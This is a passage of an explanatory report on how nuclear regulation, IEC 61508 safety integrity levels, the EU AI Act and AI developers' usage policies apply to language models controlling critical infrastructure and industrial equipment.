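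A "generally sufficient" framework may still leave applicants unsure what evidence to submit. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reported that the assessment had found potential gaps in 71 guides. The gaps fell into eight categories, including tests that may omit AI and guides that imply manual actions. An NRC working group preferred new guidance to new rules, and ranked both starting a rulemaking and leaving everything unchanged among its less desirable options. Dennis noted that without guidance, applicants and evaluators have difficulty judging whether an application is complete.

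Nuclear Engineering International explains that companies may want to use language models for work that radiation safety staff do now, such as tracking regulations and writing reports, but the guides imply that only certified professionals can perform certain tasks. The same problem would arise if a model took over part of a licensed controller's job.

Stephen Saunders, in an opinion piece for Fierce Network, argues that the NRC was wrong to treat AI largely like other software, though he welcomes its newer research. He also objects to a proposal to cut the agency's 2027 budget by about 8 percent and eliminate nearly 200 positions. He says the cuts are meant to weaken the regulator, but that is his inference. Still, general rules rely on staff who can judge each application, so losing those staff would matter more than it would under rules that spelled out every test.

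### Integrity levels and simple trips

Much industrial equipment outside aviation follows IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, or a standard derived from it. IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level limits the chance that protection fails when needed, if it only has to act occasionally, or the number of dangerous failures per hour, if it works continuously.

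| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

A developer can't claim a level on the basis of test results alone, because the standard also sets requirements for design, checking and maintenance. For a language model, these requirements raise much the same problems as aviation's software standards.

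However, the standard lets a plant use an ordinary controller with no integrity level if separate protection reduces the risk enough. Suppose a model controls the pressure in a tank and makes a dangerous mistake once a year, and the owner wants less than one explosion in 2,000 years. The plant then needs a trip (an independent device that opens a relief valve at a set pressure) that fails less than once in 2,000 demands, which is SIL 3. If the model makes a dangerous mistake only once in ten years, the trip can fail up to once in 200 demands, which is SIL 2.

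Automatic safety trips are the strongest reason to think that a model could safely control some industrial equipment before it controls aircraft. A pressure sensor and a valve can prevent an explosion regardless of why the model made its mistake. No comparably simple device can keep a sector full of aircraft safely separated. Safety still depends on the trip working independently of the model and covering every dangerous mistake, and a pressure trip would not stop a model from mixing the wrong chemicals.

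The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, but only as a technique for correcting faults, though people sometimes cite the standard as forbidding AI. It was not written with modern language models in mind. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI into three groups: AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs extra methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are available. A large language model that performed a safety function itself would probably fall into the last group. The report is advisory and sets no requirements for certification.

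### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main safety requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Air traffic control isn't on that list.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or performance. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, even if its supplier describes it as an efficiency tool.

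Suppose a model adjusts chlorine doses to save a water company money. If a bad dose could poison customers, the model looks like a safety component despite its commercial purpose. Its status is less clear if an independent monitor would cut off an overdose. The supplier could argue that a failure of the model would then endanger nobody. A regulator could reply that the monitor exists only because a failure of the model would be dangerous.

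Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight, and it mentions automation bias by name. The people overseeing a system must be able to override its output, stop it in a safe state, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since teaching students about the bias only partly reduced their errors in the earlier experiment. The requirement to stop safely is more demanding, because switching off a model doesn't make the grid or the reactor safe unless something else can take over.

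The 2026 amendments also postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including water and electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. If a supplier lawfully puts one unit of a system into service before its deadline, later units of the same model can generally remain exempt as long as the design does not change. An operator that froze a model's version to keep its behaviour stable might therefore also postpone its obligations under the Act. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

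Most of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to products under civil aviation law, so White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* could mislead readers by giving aviation equipment as an example of products with the 2028 date. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 amendments extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation but kept aviation's own authorities and approval procedures.

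The European Union also lets member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in products covered by these separate laws. A state that does so must adopt detailed rules protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The change could make trials easier to arrange, but they must still comply with aviation law, and operators can't bypass the aviation authorities.

### What developers' terms allow

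An operator also needs the model supplier's permission. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review, and those areas include critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. Under these policies, a model could draft switching instructions for a grid operator to approve, but could not send them without human review.

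Google Cloud's standard terms bar customers from using its services for activities in which a failure could be expected to cause death or serious injury. Older versions gave nuclear facilities and air traffic control as examples. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 forbids helping anyone to disrupt power grids, water treatment or air traffic control, but that rule wouldn't stop a utility from using Claude in its own control room.

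Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models goes further, prohibiting uses related to operating critical infrastructure or transportation technologies that carry a risk of death or injury, even with human review. This limits operators' ability to avoid model changes by downloading an open-weight model and running a fixed version. An operator could instead choose a model with a more permissive licence or negotiate a separate contract with a developer. The contract would have to settle how long the developer supports the approved version, who reports newly discovered faults, and who pays if the model contributes to an accident.
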